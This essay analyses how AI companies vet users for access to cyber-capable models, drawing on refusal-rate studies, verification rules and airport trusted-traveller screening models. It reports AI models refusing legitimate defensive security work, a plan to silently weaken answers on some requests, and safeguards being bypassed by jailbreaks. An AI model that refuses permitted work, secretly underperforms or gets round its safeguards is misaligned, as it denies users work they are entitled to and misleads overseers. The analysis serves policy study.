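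The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that many less capable models could identify the same ones. If that is right, the suspension did little to stop attackers from finding flaws like these, while defenders lost the whole model for more than two weeks. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but anyone with access to the other models and the report could repeat the test.

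### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Companies face the same choice of threshold each time a user sends a request. The classifiers on Fable 5 block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, because a few might not be. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also accepted many false positives in biology, because misuse could be catastrophic.

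The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards. A weak jailbreak may unblock only requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

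Few researchers have measured how often safeguards block real defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender at an authorised event, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent.

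Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent tasks:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8 percent of students' prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of those that did not. This difference alone does not show that mentioning permission caused the refusals, because students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts without the claim, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. They suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers often make them too.

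These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The researchers also used automatic pattern matching to find refusals and counted vague answers as refusals. The study's method is still useful because it counts mistaken refusals only among people known to be legitimate.

The figures for current models do not separate correct blocks from wrong ones. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions at launch. This figure covers biology and other subjects as well as cybersecurity, and it is an average over all users. Most users never ask about exploits, so the rate for a security professional could be many times higher.

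Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. In September, Axios reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says that it still has a wide safety margin and that its safeguards trigger more readily than those of the less capable Opus 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it had about 60 percent fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A user who got the full benefit of both reductions would see about a sixth as many blocks as with Fable 5.

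Anthropic considers the safeguards on Fable 5.2 as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If that is right, it has raised the ROC curve, catching as many attackers with fewer false alarms. Enlarging the safety margin had only moved the safeguards along the curve, catching more attackers but causing more false alarms. Users would benefit from a published test of the detection and false alarm rates on the same set of requests, because a company can always reduce false alarms by loosening its safeguards and letting more attackers through.

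Companies can also make their false positive rates look better by defining "false positive" narrowly. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use. Blocks on log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware count, because Anthropic lists all three as benign, but a block on an authorised penetration test does not, because Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop penetration testing by anyone. A full count would include these legitimate testers, as well as people whose applications the company wrongly refused.

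### Correcting a wrong refusal

Any threshold will produce mistakes, so the people affected need a way to correct them. The US Congress ordered an appeals procedure for airline passengers in 2004, and in 2007 it required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up an office to handle their complaints promptly and fairly. DHS must also keep records of people it has misidentified and correct its errors.

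Travellers can file a complaint online or by mail through the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, or DHS TRIP, and receive a number for tracking it. DHS is supposed to request supporting information within 30 days. If the problem came from a similar name on a watch list, DHS tells the traveller how to resolve it, which may involve carrying a letter from DHS and showing it at check-in. A traveller who disagrees with the outcome can appeal, although the courts can review very few decisions based on Secure Flight records.

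Watch lists are large enough to make such confusion likely. The Congressional Research Service reported that the government's main terrorist watch list grew from fewer than 400,000 names in 2008 to more than 500,000 identities by September 2012. Passengers could follow their complaints through the system, but as of 2014 the government had not disclosed whether the redress scheme and its efforts to clean up the lists had reduced false alarms.

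PreCheck has a separate procedure for rejected applicants. They have 30 days to give notice of an appeal, and they must supply certified copies of records showing that the TSA's information was wrong. They do not get back the application fee, which was $85 in 2014.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days but offers no appeal. It recommends reapplying for people whose situation has changed or who have stronger evidence. Applicants cannot edit or withdraw an application after submitting it, so anyone who notices a mistake has to wait for a decision. Seven days is short compared with most government procedures, but reapplying gives little help to someone whose reviewer misread good evidence. It also gives attackers repeated chances to probe the screening process.

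*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic's email to a successful applicant, warns that approved users may still encounter blocks on legitimate work. They can report a suspected false positive on a form, and staff will review that block. This helps Anthropic improve the classifier, but a team responding to an attack may not be able to wait for the review.

OpenAI gives rejected individuals less help. They can try again if the verification page offers another attempt. If they remain ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or describe the checks behind the result. Keeping support staff from granting access may be sensible, since attackers would try to talk them into it, but then someone else should have the authority to correct mistakes.

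After discovering a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and called the problem its own error, but the users had to reapply under the current requirements with no guarantee of approval. Rechecking the accounts was reasonable if the problem might have let in the wrong people, but OpenAI could still have reviewed these users' new applications first or given them a named contact.

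An appeal is a second check on people the first check flagged, so the earlier arithmetic applies to it too. If all 10,040 flagged applicants in the example appealed to an independent reviewer with the same error rates, about 9,000 legitimate people would get access, along with four or five attackers. Allowing appeals is therefore worthwhile unless a wrong approval does more than about 2,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. An appeal that repeats the first check on the same evidence would correct very few wrong refusals.

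### Legitimate users whom the rules exclude

Entry requirements exclude some honest professionals before their applications are assessed. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI refuses anyone whose identity check shows an age under 18. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Anthropic excludes users of its free plan, and its individual applicants need an original government photo ID and a phone with a camera.

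People who work for an organisation may depend on someone else to apply, because only an owner or administrator can submit an organisation's application to Anthropic. Individual applicants to OpenAI need a security setting that it does not offer on employer-managed accounts, so a security engineer whose employer has not joined Daybreak would need a personal account.

A small firm faces extra conditions for penetration testing if it has no recognised accreditation, no recent public credit for finding a flaw and neither of the two industry memberships that Anthropic accepts. It must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and show evidence of recent work for a client. A consultant working alone cannot meet the staffing condition, and experienced testers who founded a company six months ago cannot meet the age condition. Either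 could still qualify by getting public credit for finding a flaw, but that takes time and some luck.

PreCheck has similar exclusions. In 2014 it accepted applications only from US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents. Convictions for certain crimes disqualified an applicant, generally for seven years after the court's decision or five years after release from prison. The Congressional Research Service noted that some people might not apply because they would lose the fee if the TSA rejected them. Counts of wrongly refused applicants leave out these people, as well as researchers who read the AI companies' conditions and decide not to apply.

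Excluding a group is justified as a security measure only if the group contains a larger share of attackers or the company cannot check its members. The second reason may explain some of OpenAI's regional limits, which the company attributes to its identity-verification and eligibility requirements. The Gore Commission similarly wanted authorities to look more closely at airline passengers they did not know enough about, but those passengers were searched and then boarded. A researcher in an unsupported region has no comparable way to resolve the doubt, however good their record is.

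The case for the staffing condition is weaker. Two certificates are some evidence that a firm does real testing work, but many consultants work alone, and doing so is hardly a sign of criminal intent. Anthropic could accept other evidence from solo consultants, such as references from several clients, and limit each to one user account.

### How much to explain

Telling rejected applicants the reason lets them correct a mistake or supply a missing document, but an attacker can use the same explanation to prepare a better application. The explanation helps an attacker less when the missing evidence is hard to fake.

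Anthropic already publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant. An attacker cannot get a testing accreditation just by knowing that it would help, so Anthropic could safely tell a rejected firm that its accreditation had expired. It could also tell a firm that the names on its certificate and application did not match. An attacker with a stolen certificate already knows this, and an honest firm can often clear up the mismatch in a day.

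Other signals are useful only while they remain secret. If attackers learn that a company is suspicious of certain ways of paying or connecting to its service, they can easily switch to others. CAPS kept its criteria secret for the same reason. When a refusal is based on such a signal, the company could give the applicant only a general reason, such as a failed identity check, and have a reviewer who did not make the original decision examine the details.

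Companies can say more about blocked requests, because users usually notice when a model stops helping. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at some requests about developing AI models, without telling the user. The software developer Willison reported that after a public outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and made this safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as those about cyber and biology already did, and developers using the API, which connects other programs to the models, would receive a reason for each refusal.

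A visible block shows an attacker which wording failed, but a hidden one can badly mislead a defender. If a model deliberately gives a weak answer about a suspicious file, a security team may conclude that the file is harmless. If the model had openly refused, the team would know to find the answer some other way.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" for deciding who gets access, so that the company would not have to choose arbitrarily. Individual applicants can see whether their plan and security key qualify, which meets part of that promise. The identity decision is harder to reconcile with it, because applicants who cannot learn which criterion decided their case cannot tell an objective refusal from an arbitrary one.

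## Checking identity and professional standing

The thresholds above depend on a check's error rates, which in turn depend on what applicants have to show and how carefully reviewers examine it. Evidence is useful to the extent that legitimate applicants are more likely than attackers to have it.

Suppose 60 percent of legitimate applicants hold a certificate in offensive security, but only 6 percent of attackers do. Of the 100,000 applicants in the earlier example, three attackers and about 60,000 legitimate people would have one. The odds that a certificate holder is an attacker would be about 1 to 20,000, compared with 1 to 2,000 for all applicants. But requiring the certificate would turn away about 40,000 legitimate people, so it makes sense to accept alternatives.

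Anthropic's requirements get stricter with each tier. Anthropic last updated them on 6 October 2026, with one change due on 15 December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or business check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Professional evidence | A description of the work | Proof of offensive security work | Proof of authority to test critical systems |
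| Background checks on staff | Not required | Organisation attests to them | Organisation attests to them |
| Login | Multi-factor, and phishing-resistant from 15 December | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| Devices | No condition | Organisation controls them | Organisation manages them and protects them from malware |

Multi-factor login requires something beyond a password, such as a code from a phone. Phishing-resistant versions also protect against fake login pages that trick people into entering those codes.

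### A real person

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and does not accept photocopies. It may also ask for a live selfie. The document is evidence that a government has recognised someone of that name, and the selfie lets the company compare the applicant's face with the photo. If both checks work, the company knows that the applicant is a real person who is not using a stranger's document.

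Confirming that an applicant's passport is genuine hardly changes the odds that they are an attacker, since criminals have passports too. The check mainly helps with accountability, because someone who misuses a model under their real name is easier to ban and, in a country whose police will act, to prosecute.

Knowing an applicant's name also helps a company recognise them if they come back. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a separate check for organisations using its API. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who attempt more. This rule makes it harder for a rejected applicant to start again with a new account, but it could also block an honest person who has to change accounts.

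Something like this may have happened to a user who had been in Trusted Access since April. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user's work email address was not eligible for the required security setting, and OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal address. The user opened a new account and completed the identity check, but was then told that OpenAI could not verify them or that the account was ineligible. The post does not establish the cause, though a limit of one account per person would produce this result.

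The evidence that the companies openly ask individuals for is mostly proof of identity. OpenAI lists steps for choosing a plan, securing the account and verifying identity, but none for submitting a certificate or a client's reference. It also says it considers risk and intended use, so its decisions may rest on more than these steps. Anthropic asks applicants for Defense Access to describe their security work, but an attacker can write such a description as easily as anyone else.

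This is a light check, but it may be enough for Daybreak Blue, which gives users little extra help with advanced offensive work. A wrong approval for Anthropic's Defense Access could do more harm because it includes Mythos models.

### A registered business

An organisation applying to Anthropic gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI begins with a form. Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses, then emails the contact named on the form to ask for the information needed for a "Know Your Business" check. After this check, OpenAI itself reviews whether the organisation is eligible and suitable, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

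A registration number that matches an official record shows that a legal entity exists, but not who controls it or whether it does any security work. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) explains that people can set up a shell company, which has no real business of its own, online in hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies are legal and have ordinary uses, such as holding property.

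Official registers may contain only what a company's founders entered. When Findley and colleagues wrote, British law required owners to declare themselves on the national register, but they did not have to provide proof, and one was listed as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

Banking rules distinguish a company's legal owner, who may be a stand-in, from its beneficial owner, the person who controls it. Anthropic's published instructions ask about the organisation and the applicant but do not mention beneficial owners. This omission hardly matters for a large listed company, because its business is public knowledge. At a small private firm, however, the applicant may have little say over how the firm uses the model, so Anthropic would do well to ask who the beneficial owner is.

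Anthropic requires some small testing firms to be at least one year old. This gives some protection, because an attacker cannot qualify with a newly created company. But a company can reach that age without doing any work, so the rule is useful mainly when combined with evidence of recent work.

### The rest of the staff

An organisation's application identifies the person who submits it, but other people will use the model. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval for Defense Access applies to every user automatically. For Red Team Access, the organisation's administrators choose the users.

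Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they carry out background checks. An employer can often check its staff better than Anthropic can, because it has met them, can contact their previous employers and may have a legal right to ask about convictions. It also suffers directly if it hires a criminal to test its own network.

The weakness of an attestation is that it is the applicant's own statement. "Background check" can mean a search of court records or a phone call to a former manager, and Anthropic does not specify which in its instructions. Anthropic could set a minimum standard and ask a sample of organisations to show that they meet it. It could also verify each Red Team user's identity itself, as it already does for individual researchers, because each organisation has at most 75 users.

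### Skill and reputation

For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the organisation really does offensive security work. An established testing firm needs only one of four proofs, in its own name:

| Proof | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws | The firm found and reported a real flaw |
| Authority to assign numbers in that catalogue | The catalogue's administrators have given it a formal role |
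| Full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams | Other security teams have accepted it |
| Accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO | An outside body has assessed it for testing or assessment work |

Firms can submit whichever proof they already have, so fewer are wrongly refused, but attackers can also choose the proof that is easiest to get, which is probably the CVE credit. A credit used to be good evidence of skill because finding a new flaw took a capable researcher. Now that freely available models can find flaws, a person with modest skill may be able to use them to earn a credit. Anthropic could respond by considering the severity of the flaw or asking for several credits over a longer period.

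Small firms with none of these proofs have to rely partly on their testers' certificates. Anthropic accepts the OSCP, for example, which requires candidates to break into test machines in an exam. Passing shows that the holder can attack a system, a skill that both professional testers and capable criminals need.

Evidence of skill is most useful against beginners. A criminal who cannot write an exploit would gain a great deal from a model that can, and is unlikely to have a certificate or a published record. A skilled criminal is more likely to qualify, but would gain less because they already have some of the ability the model provides.

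In-house teams must show that their organisation has a security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the security section of an annual report or a bug bounty that has run for a year. They must also name the team and its lead, and supply certificates, public research or a redacted report of an internal test.

Evidence about the security programme is useful for a different reason from the certificates. A company with audited security is less likely to let an outsider take over its account. It also probably has a real business to protect, and so more to lose from an investigation than an attacker using a new company.

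When applicants submit evidence, Anthropic prefers links to public registers, certification directories and issuers' pages, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. To get a fake certificate past a check of the issuer's directory, a forger would have to alter the directory too. Anthropic also checks that the name on the evidence matches the applicant's, since someone else's genuine certificate would pass the directory check.

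Redacted reports are much weaker evidence. The firm has good confidentiality reasons for removing the client's name, but without it the reviewer cannot ask the client whether the test took place. Anthropic accepts a client reference instead from small firms. If the reviewer contacts the client through its public phone number, the reference is better evidence than a document the applicant wrote.

### Permission for a test

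A qualified tester still needs permission from the owner of each system. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. OpenAI requires users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and lists legal attestations among its controls.

These are promises about future conduct. The company approves the team once, perhaps months before a particular test, and does not see the authorisation for each test. A redacted statement of work shows at most that a client once permitted a different test.

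A user who promises to follow the rules cannot later claim not to have known them, and the company has clear grounds for ending access if the user breaks that promise. But the model still cannot verify whether the owner of a particular machine has agreed.

A company could ask a website's owner to prove control by placing a code on the site, much as the organisations that issue web security certificates do. The model could then work more freely on that site than on others. This check would slow down urgent work, and it would not cover every job, since testers also examine office networks and unreleased software that have no public address. Still, it would replace a general promise with evidence about the actual target, which a professional certificate does not provide.

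### The same person at the next login

A company may check an applicant's face once and then let the account use its models for months. It needs some assurance that the person logging in later is the one it approved.

OpenAI relies on physical security keys for individual users. Each key contains a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to answer a fresh challenge at each login. Someone with only a stolen password cannot answer the challenge, and a fake login page cannot collect anything reusable. OpenAI also checks the key's signed information about its model, and it rejects login secrets stored on a phone or in a password manager because users could copy some of them to other devices.

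Individuals must secure their account before starting the identity check, so OpenAI never attaches a verified identity to an account protected only by a password. If a user later turns off the required security setting and loses access, they must secure the account again and repeat the identity check.

OpenAI has published several deadlines for these rules:

| Deadline in 2026 | Users | Requirement |
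|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Individuals using the most capable and permissive cyber models | Advanced Account Security |
| 1 September | All individual Daybreak accounts | A physical key as well |
| 1 October | Individuals who already had access | Both, in order to keep it |

The June date comes from OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, which describes a setting that replaces passwords with stronger methods and generally accepts software versions of the key. The August announcement of Daybreak Blue and Red set the September date for every individual account. OpenAI's help page listed the same date for existing users at the time, but it now lists 1 October, so OpenAI seems to have allowed them an extra month. New applicants get no extra time, because they need a key before they can verify their identity.

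These deadlines don't apply to access through an organisation. OpenAI initially let organisations skip Advanced Account Security if they attested that they used phishing-resistant login, and it now requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red. People who missed the individual deadline would keep ChatGPT but return to standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

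The extra security can also make access harder for legitimate users. Someone who loses every key must use a recovery code and then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot bypass this process, which protects the account against a persuasive caller, but a user who also loses the codes may never get back in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* adds that keys may be unavailable in some countries and hard to use for people with limited dexterity or vision.

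Forrester also points out that a program could not run unattended overnight if every request needed someone to use the key. But if one login covers many requests, an attacker who takes over the session after login does not need the key. Logging in with a key also shows only that the person has it, and an approved user can give it to someone else.

### How well firms identify their customers

Banks and company-formation firms have had know-your-customer rules for decades, and researchers have tested their compliance. In the main experiment, reported in *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In each email, they asked for a new company, stressed confidentiality and asked what identification the firm would need.

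International standards require countries to ensure that authorities can identify a company's beneficial owner. In practice this depends on the firm that sets up the company, because few others hold the information. The researchers counted a firm's reply as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and partly compliant if it asked for weaker identification.

Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none at all. Outside the separate American sample, a customer would have had to approach about 12 firms on average to get an offer of an untraceable company.

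The researchers also varied how suspicious the customer looked and assigned the versions at random. The low-risk customer came from a small, rich country such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer came from a country that people associate with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Another version offered extra money for confidentiality. The international sample gave these results, as shares of all enquiries:

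| Customer | No reply | Refused | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

Under a risk-based approach, firms should ask suspicious customers for more proof. Instead, more firms ignored these customers than ignored low-risk ones, and the corruption-risk customer was about as likely as the low-risk one to get an offer that required no ID.

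Findley and colleagues stress that firms asked riskier customers for certified ID less often, but most of that difference arose because fewer firms replied to those customers. Among firms that did reply, 34 percent asked the low-risk customer for certified ID, compared with 33 percent for the corruption-risk customer and 37 percent for the terrorism-risk customer. This comparison is less reliable than the one across all enquiries, because firms that answered a suspicious email may differ from those that answered an ordinary one. Neither comparison gives much sign that suspicion led to a closer check.

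Telling firms about the rules did not help, even when the email mentioned penalties. Regulation seems to have made more difference. In several countries that regulated these firms, the firms almost always asked for identification. Firms in tax havens, which had come under heavy international pressure, did better than those in rich countries. In the American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents.

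A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. Ten percent of enquiries led to an offer without ID, compared with 8.7 percent a decade earlier, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and colleagues caution that the two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline may not be real. Governments had introduced stricter rules on company ownership between the rounds, but there is no sign in the figures that these had worked.

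Banks did little better in a related experiment, reported in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024). The researchers set up 12 real shell companies with different levels of apparent risk, then approached about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers and gave little attention to how much money a customer might bring. The researchers suggest that banks were following routines instead of weighing risk against reward.

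When banks and intermediaries did ask for documents, about a third of the requests did not specify that the papers had to identify the beneficial owner (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021), so a representative's passport would have been enough.

These results apply only partly to AI companies. The most basic failure, forgetting or declining to ask for ID, is unlikely when software puts every individual applicant through the same steps. The incentives also differ, because a firm that sells an untraceable company rarely suffers when the buyer commits fraud with it, whereas an AI company can expect public anger and government attention if its model is used in a major attack. The experiments also measured only whether firms asked for documents, not how well anyone detects forged ones.

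The banks' routines are a more relevant warning. Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already running late, and a hurried reviewer may only confirm that each item is present. The reviewer would then approve an attacker who had every item and reject an honest newcomer who lacked one. A better reviewer would also consider whether the items are consistent with each other, for example whether a firm that advertises website testing has a plausible reason to ask for help with power-grid software.

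Revenue could also influence access decisions. When a customer offered the company-formation firms extra money, the share asking for certified ID fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, although fewer waived ID altogether. OpenAI says no purchase or contract guarantees Daybreak access. Keeping sales staff out of access decisions would make that rule easier to follow.

### OpenAI's verification fault

Automatic checks can go wrong for many people at once. By August 2026, OpenAI had found a technical problem that led it to remove some individual users from Daybreak Blue. It has not said what the problem was, how many accounts it affected or how long it lasted, and it has not said that any of the users were attackers.

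The fault probably made some approvals unreliable, since OpenAI withdrew approvals and asked people to verify again. It may have let through people who did not meet the requirements, or left no record that approved people had met them. In either case, everyone affected could be a legitimate professional.

One user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes receiving a welcome email, using Daybreak for a day and then losing access without explanation. When they tried to restart verification, their account showed as unverified or ineligible. Another user reports the same problem even though the system still listed their account and plan as eligible. Nobody in the thread confirms that a fault caused the loss of access.

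At the time, OpenAI did not let people who failed verification retry or appeal, according to its help page. It has since begun to let some rejected applicants try again. That is an improvement, because a company that has found one fault in its software should expect some of its refusals to be mistaken too.

A software fault can affect everyone who goes through the same step, while a careless human reviewer makes mistakes on only some of the applications they handle. But a company that records which version of each check an applicant passed can quickly find everyone affected. OpenAI could then withdraw their access, which would be much harder if it had kept only a list of approved names.

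A similar fault in approving Red users would be far more serious, so OpenAI has good reason to have a person confirm those decisions.

### What airport vetting adds

The TSA can use a PreCheck applicant's fingerprints to find a criminal record even if the applicant has changed their name. An AI company can confirm a user's name from a passport and a selfie, but it cannot look the user up in police files or intelligence databases, so it mostly has to judge people by documents and public reputation.

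A company could pay a commercial firm to search criminal records where the law allows it. A clean record may be weak evidence that an applicant is not an attacker, though, because many hackers are never caught. In an invented example where 95 percent of legitimate applicants and 80 percent of attackers have clean records, a clean record reduces the odds that an applicant is an attacker by only about a sixth. The effect will be small whenever most attackers have no convictions. A relevant conviction is more informative, so the search may still be worthwhile for Red Team users, who are few and can do the most damage.

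The TSA's published list of disqualifying crimes, with time limits, would be easy to copy. People can check it in advance to see whether a past conviction rules them out. Some respected security professionals broke the law when they were young, and a clear limit of, say, seven years would be fairer to them than an unexplained refusal.

Airport staff or machines also compare each traveller with an identity document on every trip, even if the traveller joined PreCheck years ago. AI companies check a user's face at enrolment and the key or login after that. They could ask for a new selfie once a year and whenever an account's security settings change. A selfie before every session would annoy users and be impossible for automated work.

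A penetration-testing firm may have years of published research, accreditations and clients who will vouch for it. An attacker would need a long time to build such a record as a cover, so an AI company can learn a good deal about an established firm without access to police files. Aviation has no real equivalent of this professional evidence. The TSA does not need to know whether PreCheck applicants are good at their jobs, and most travellers could not offer much public proof of honesty. An AI company can learn much less about a newcomer than about an established firm, whereas the TSA can search a newcomer's criminal record as easily as anyone else's.

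## Deciding how much scrutiny to lift from approved users

Even a company that checks users carefully will approve some attackers, so it has to decide how much of its usual scrutiny to lift from approved users. Lifting more helps legitimate users do their work, but it helps approved attackers just as much. Airports face the same choice with trusted travellers, and researchers have worked out when searching some passengers less makes flying safer overall.

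### A model of a trusted-traveller programme

*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), written for RAND, an American research institute, a few months before PreCheck opened, uses a model to compare two airports. One searches everyone equally. The other gives vetted travellers a lighter search in a trusted lane and uses all the effort it saves to search everyone else more closely in the ordinary lanes.

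To compare the two airports, the researchers needed a rule for how detection depends on effort. They borrowed one from the mathematical theory of search:

P = 1 − e^(−r)

P is the probability that a search catches an attacker, r is the effort spent on each person, and e is a constant, about 2.718. As effort increases, the probability of detection rises quickly at first and then levels off, because the longer a screener searches, the fewer missed weapons are left to find. Experiments on how long screeners look at X-ray images have produced similar curves.

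Equivalently, if an ordinary search misses 20 percent of attackers, a search with k times the effort misses 0.2^k of them. Doubling the effort cuts the share missed to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), and halving it raises the share to about 45 percent (the square root of 0.2).

### The central case, step by step

Suppose 100 attackers try to get through in a year and the ordinary search catches 80. Without a trusted lane, 20 get through. Now suppose half of all travellers apply for trusted status, and the background check rejects 70 percent of the attackers who apply and 20 percent of the legitimate applicants. That leaves 40 percent of travellers in the trusted lane and 60 percent in the ordinary lanes.

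The airport now cuts the search of trusted travellers by 75 percent. If an ordinary search costs one unit of effort, the calculation for every 100 travellers goes like this:

1. The airport saves 0.75 units on each of 40 trusted travellers, or 30 units.
2. It shares those 30 units among the other 60 travellers, who now get 1.5 units each.
3. The closer search misses 0.2^1.5 of attackers, or 8.9 percent.
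4. The trusted search, with 0.25 units, misses 0.2^0.25 of attackers, or 66.9 percent.

If no attacker applies for trusted status, all 100 face the closer search and 8.9 get through on average, less than half as many as without the programme.

If all 100 attackers apply, the check rejects 70 and approves 30. About 6.3 of those rejected get through the ordinary lanes, and about 20.1 of those approved get through the trusted lane. Total leakage is about 26, which is worse than having no programme.

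A smaller cut does better. If c is the cut as a fraction of the ordinary search, the leakage when every attacker applies is

70 × 0.2^(1 + 2c/3) + 30 × 0.2^(1 − c)

The 2/3 appears because there are 40 trusted travellers for every 60 others. As c grows, fewer attackers get through the ordinary lanes and more get through the trusted lane:

| Cut in the trusted search | Through the ordinary lanes | Through the trusted lane | Total |
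|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| 16% | 11.8 | 7.8 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 13.4 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 6.3 | 20.1 | 26.3 |

Jackson and colleagues give 19.6 as the lowest leakage possible in this case. The rest of the table is a new calculation from their formula. The best cut is about 16 percent, and any cut above about 32 percent leaves the airport less safe than before.

### What protects the programme

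The researchers repeated the calculation for different numbers of applicants and for a better background check, which rejects 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of other applicants. (A heading in their paper misprints the 10 as 20, but the results fit 10.) These are some of their results, each with the best possible cut of up to 75 percent:

| Travellers applying | Attackers the check rejects | Leakage if no attacker applies | If 25% apply | If 50% apply | If all apply |
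|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 17.7 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 70% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 90% | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 50% | 70% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 90% | 7.5 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

Much of this table depends on whether the trusted lane takes a larger share of all travellers than of attackers. If it does, some cut in the lane's scrutiny will reduce leakage. In the central case, the lane takes 40 percent of travellers and 30 percent of attackers, so a small cut helps. If only a quarter of travellers apply, it takes 20 percent of travellers but still 30 percent of attackers, so every cut increases leakage.

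High public participation therefore protects the programme, because the screening effort saved on trusted travellers goes into a closer search of everyone else. A high detection rate in the background check also protects it, by sending more attackers to that closer search. When every attacker applies, the detection rate matters most. Raising it by ten percentage points from the central case would lower the leakage from 19.6 to 18.0, compared with 18.6 for ten points more participation and 19.0 for ten points fewer false positives.

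Nobody knows what share of attackers will apply, and an airport can rarely adjust its searches one percent at a time. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise choosing conditions in which any plausible cut in searches is better than having no programme. The better check meets this condition when half of travellers apply. Even if every attacker also applies, cutting searches by the full 75 percent gives a leakage of about 13.

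They cap the cut at 75 percent, because an attacker might trick or force an honest trusted traveller into carrying a weapon. With no search at all, an attacker could also bring a much larger weapon. They call the exact limit arbitrary.

The formula assumes that screening improves more smoothly with added resources than it really does. An airport either installs a scanner or doesn't, and extra staff don't catch more attackers if they have nothing to do. Jackson and colleagues also assume that stronger searches don't deter attackers, though some would choose another target. They consider the results best-case estimates, more useful for comparing designs than for predicting numbers. The journal version (2012) kept the main conclusion that attackers' attempts to exploit a programme reduce its benefits but don't always eliminate them.

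### Studies of PreCheck

Few researchers could directly measure PreCheck's effect on attackers. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, estimated how it changed the chance that a terrorist group could bring down an airliner. They estimated that with half of passengers in PreCheck, the checkpoint would have a 30 percent chance of stopping the bomber, up from 25 percent without the programme. When they included everything else that could stop the attack, from police work to a faulty bomb, its chance of success fell from about 7.4 percent without PreCheck to 6.9 percent with it.

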